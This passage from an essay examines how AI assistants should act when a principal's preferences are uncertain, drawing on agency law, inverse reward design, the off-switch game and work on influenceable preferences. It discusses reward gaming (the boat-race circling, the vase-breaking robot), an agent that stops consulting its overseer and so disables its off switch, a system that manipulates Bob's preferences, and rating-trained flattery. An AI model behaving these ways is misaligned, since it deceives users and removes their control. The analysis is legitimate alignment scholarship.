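Here π(s) is the probability that she will have taste s, and uₛ(x) is how much she would then value option x. The formula assumes that she will pick the best option on the menu for the taste she turns out to have.

Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate the idea with someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose each is equally likely, and she gets 10 from the dish she turns out to want and 4 from the other. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to her, and one that serves both is worth 10. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 to keep both options, whether by paying for a refundable fare or by putting up with a question from her assistant. On this view, the people in Yan's experiment who chose "ask" for most categories may simply have wanted to keep their options open.

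Kreps's result is about how people behave, so it doesn't require the future tastes to exist already. But the person choosing must allow for them. Ahn and Sarver compare people's choices between menus with their later choices from those menus to identify when someone has completely overlooked a taste that then appears. A person who never considers that she might want steak will see no reason to avoid the salad restaurant. Similarly, a principal who can't imagine changing her mind will place too little value on being asked what she wants.

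Kreps also assumes that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one. This assumption doesn't fit the teacher with bipolar disorder, who wrote her self-binding directive to remove an option.

### Reading an old instruction in new circumstances

Human agents often have to act on instructions that don't fit what has happened. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives a standard that American courts often follow. An agent has authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes the principal wants her to take the action, given what the principal has communicated. A companion rule, quoted by Open Casebook, extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". The casebook asks whether someone told to fix the brakes may order the parts,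 or open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The rule surely covers ordering the parts but not opening a laboratory.

The timing matters because the agent may have learned something since receiving the instruction. Suppose the traveller tells her assistant that she now has to give a talk an hour after landing. The assistant then has more reason to think she would pay $30 over her limit for a direct flight. Her explicit limit still counts, though, and the assistant should ask her if it can reach her.

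This standard concerns what the agent could reasonably believe from her words and aims, so it doesn't require her to have had a view about Madrid and is useful even when preferences are constructed. But it determines only whether the agent was entitled to book a flight, not which flight would have been better for her.

### Implied terms for machines

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train many AI systems. They argue that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but it scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished the course.

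In an example from earlier research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because her contract also has implied terms. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

An instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't replace those terms. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase unless it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into an AI system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want researchers to build systems that can consult those norms when a gap appears, as people do.

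Implied terms can fill a gap even when the principal never had a preference. The owner of the boxes may not have thought about vases, but "don't break other people's things" still applies. No shared norm, however, determines whether avoiding five hours in Madrid is worth the $120 difference between the two fares.

They also draw on economic research on work that is only partly measurable. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, rewarding a travel assistant for the money it saves could be worse than not rewarding savings at all, because the accounts don't record how tired the travellers are.

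### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a machine to recognise a gap in its instructions. The machine treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind.

Alice, an engineer, gives a robot a scoring rule that favours reaching a target quickly and taking dirt paths over grass. She expects only dirt and grass, but the robot is later sent somewhere with lava. If it follows the rule literally, it may drive straight into the lava, because the rule doesn't penalise lava.

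The method assumes that Alice's rule probably leads to good results in the places she was thinking of. The robot then asks how well each possible true goal would explain the rule she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | A possible true goal, as a list of weights on dirt, grass, lava and the target |
| w̃ | The weights Alice wrote |
| M̃ | The environment she had in mind |
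| φ̃ | How much of each terrain the robot would cross there if it followed her weights |
| β | How good Alice is assumed to be at writing goals |
| P(w) | How plausible the goal was before the robot saw her rule |
| Z(w) | A correction for how well the other rules she could have written would have done under w |

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In the term w·φ̃, the robot multiplies each weight by the amount of that terrain and adds up the results:

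w·φ̃ = (dirt weight × dirt crossed) + (grass weight × grass crossed) + (target weight × target reached) + (lava weight × 0)

The last term is zero because the environment Alice had in mind contained no lava, and the lava weight drops out of Z(w) for the same reason. A goal that heavily penalises lava therefore fits her rule exactly as well as one that rewards it, so the robot should conclude that her rule contains no information about lava.

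The robot still has to act on that conclusion. If it used the average of all the plausible goals, its uncertainty would make no difference, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst case among them instead. In simulations, they trained it on a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested it on maps that were 5% lava. It entered the lava much less often than a robot that took the rule literally. Both robots did worse when the software first sorted everything they saw into the known terrain types. The literal robot became more likely to mistake lava for the target, and the other robot had more trouble inferring Alice's true goal and how uncertain to be about it.

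The traveller's limit has the same kind of gap as Alice's rule. When the traveller wrote "$400", direct flights were available below that price, so the assistant would have booked one whether she hated stopovers or didn't mind them. The limit therefore doesn't show how she feels about Madrid. An assistant that recorded which fares were available when she set the limit could work this out and ask her.

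A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to addressing this. Their method also assumes that designers make independent, random errors, but the errors in the preference experiments were systematic.

More importantly, the method assumes that there is a true goal to recover. Recent work often makes the same assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a true reward function that expresses the designer's preferences but is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent works from an approximation, perhaps fitted to people's choices. The model treats the true function as random to represent the agent's ignorance of it, and doesn't allow for a designer who hasn't made up her mind.

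### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure can also let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that wants to benefit a person would let her do this. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, but doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, which gives her U; switch itself off, which gives her 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

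If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

A robot that always switched itself off would miss the benefit of good actions, and one that always acted would do harm when the action was bad. Waiting is strictly better than either policy whenever the action could turn out to be good or bad.

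People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They then let the person make errors. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

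Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. A correction is any case in which she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot gains by waiting for her answer when the first term is larger than the second, which requires the robot to be unsure of U and her answers to depend on U. If her answers don't depend on U, the first term is zero and the robot never gains by waiting.

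*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preference, and the robot uses this to estimate what she wants. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about what she wants, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot that is too uncertain will be of little use.

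### When asking pays

Neither formula includes the loss from interrupting someone. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and asking reduces the payoff by 1. The payoffs are invented, and the error rates come from the different tests and uses of coding agents described earlier, so the results are only illustrative.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Average result |
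|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Refuses | – | 0 |
| Asks a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |
| Asks someone who approves 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones | 0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30 − 1 | about 1.6 |
| Uses an automatic reviewer that blocks 0.4% of good actions and misses 17% of bad ones | 0.8 × 0.996 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.17 × 30 | about 6.9 |

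The automatic reviewer doesn't interrupt anyone, so its result doesn't include the cost of asking. With that cost, it would be about 5.9.

Asking the careless approver is worse than acting without asking, and at this cost, no change in the chance of harm would make asking her the best option. Acting beats refusing when the chance of harm is below 25%. Asking her beats acting only when the chance is above about 30%, at which point the agent should refuse. A perfect judge, by contrast, is worth asking whenever the chance of harm is between about 3% and 90%.

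Most people are somewhere in between. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the required actions. Asking such a person would yield about 4.1, twice as much as acting without asking. The automatic reviewer might not always do better than a person, either. On the deliberately ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, Claude Code's classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 32% of the authorised ones, which would yield only about 1.2. An agent facing an ambiguous request would then do better to ask a reasonably careful person than to rely on the classifier, and better still to ask her what she meant before choosing an action.

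The calculation also leaves out approval fatigue, which raises the true burden of asking above 1, so an agent should save its questions for actions that could do serious harm.

Letting the agent do this calculation itself is risky. If it concludes that its principal is a poor judge and so stops asking her, it has in effect disabled its off switch for her own good. She may be entitled to decide even if she decides badly, just as a patient may give his daughter no leeway to overrule him. The calculation is better suited to a developer deciding which requests to show, or to a principal deciding which ones she wants to see.

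### When the question changes the answer

So far, we have assumed that the action has a fixed value to the principal and that her answer is evidence of that value, of varying reliability. But an assistant booking a flight could ask either "Shall I save you $120 by flying through Madrid?" or "Shall I spend $120 to spare you five hours in an airport?" If she would say yes to either question, the assistant's choice of wording determines which flight she takes.

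If she has a settled preference, one of her two answers is a mistake, and the off-switch model still applies with a less reliable judge. If she doesn't, the question helps create the preference it was meant to discover. Asking is still useful then because her yes authorises the booking, but it doesn't confirm that the assistant guessed her tastes correctly.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences can change, including in response to an AI system's actions. A person scores each action according to her current state of mind, which the action can then alter. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a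 system that maximizes the sum of his scores will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should try to satisfy.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by changing what she wants |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
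| The person at the start | Early views become locked in, and she may be unhappy later |
| The person she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on her views allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
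| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose the correct version |
| Every version of the person she could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

They assume that the system already knows all of the person's possible preferences and how each would arise, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with an unfamiliar kind of music that Bob learns to love, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would be glad the system persisted.

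Another of their characters, Alice, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Her first request is an informal self-binding directive. The model leaves open which of her instructions counts. A procedure like the Dutch one would decide that, though it wouldn't establish whether the earlier or the later Alice is right.

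These are toy examples, built to show that each approach can fail, and they don't measure how often real assistants would influence people in this way. The changes may also be brief, as most were in the job-choice experiments, but someone who agreed to a non-refundable ticket would still be stuck with it after the change wore off. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second row of the table, because people judge each answer after reading it. This can reward flattery, or hiding information that would lower the rating. A travel assistant trained on approvals would have a similar incentive to find wording that gets people to approve.

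### Norms for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and suggest modelling this in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. For the traveller, the standards might be cost, comfort and arriving on time. When she can't weigh the standards against each other, she may find neither option better without finding them equally good, as in a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom.

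Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system follow the norms of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what the person wanted in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It respects the values behind the person's requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train chatbots partly this way, by asking raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally like it.

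A developer can write many of these norms before knowing anything about the user, which gives them a practical advantage over preferences. The rule "give the price and the travel time of both flights" applies whether or not she has a view about Madrid. It also limits the assistant's power to create her answer, although the assistant still has to mention one flight first.

The norms only partly avoid the problem of influence. An assistant that may help someone's values grow but may not manipulate that person needs a way to tell the two apart, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't obvious. Raters' judgements about what is helpful may also depend, like other judgements, on how researchers ask for them. But people can debate a norm that applies to millions of users, test it with different wordings and revise it, which they don't have time to do for one traveller when a fare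 is about to rise.

Someone also has to choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) likewise favours contractualism, the view that principles are justified by what people could agree to. It seems people could agree on rules against deception or breaking vases, but it is harder to imagine them agreeing on how firmly an assistant should resist when Alice orders fast food.

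Defenders of preference learning can reply that, even with norms, a good assistant still has to find out what each user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, but treat this as separate from learning how to help. They also accept that a learned reward function can be adequate for a narrow task in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as time against comfort in travel planning. Someone who flies every week may do this readily, but the woman going to Lisbon had never had to make this trade-off. Even a narrow task can therefore include a choice for which the user has no existing preference to learn.

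A good assistant would send her both fares and the length of the stop, and tell her when the prices are likely to change. If she is asleep, it still has to book one of the flights or risk losing both. The norms of good assistance don't determine whether $120 or five hours matters more, so she would need to choose a fallback before going to bed.
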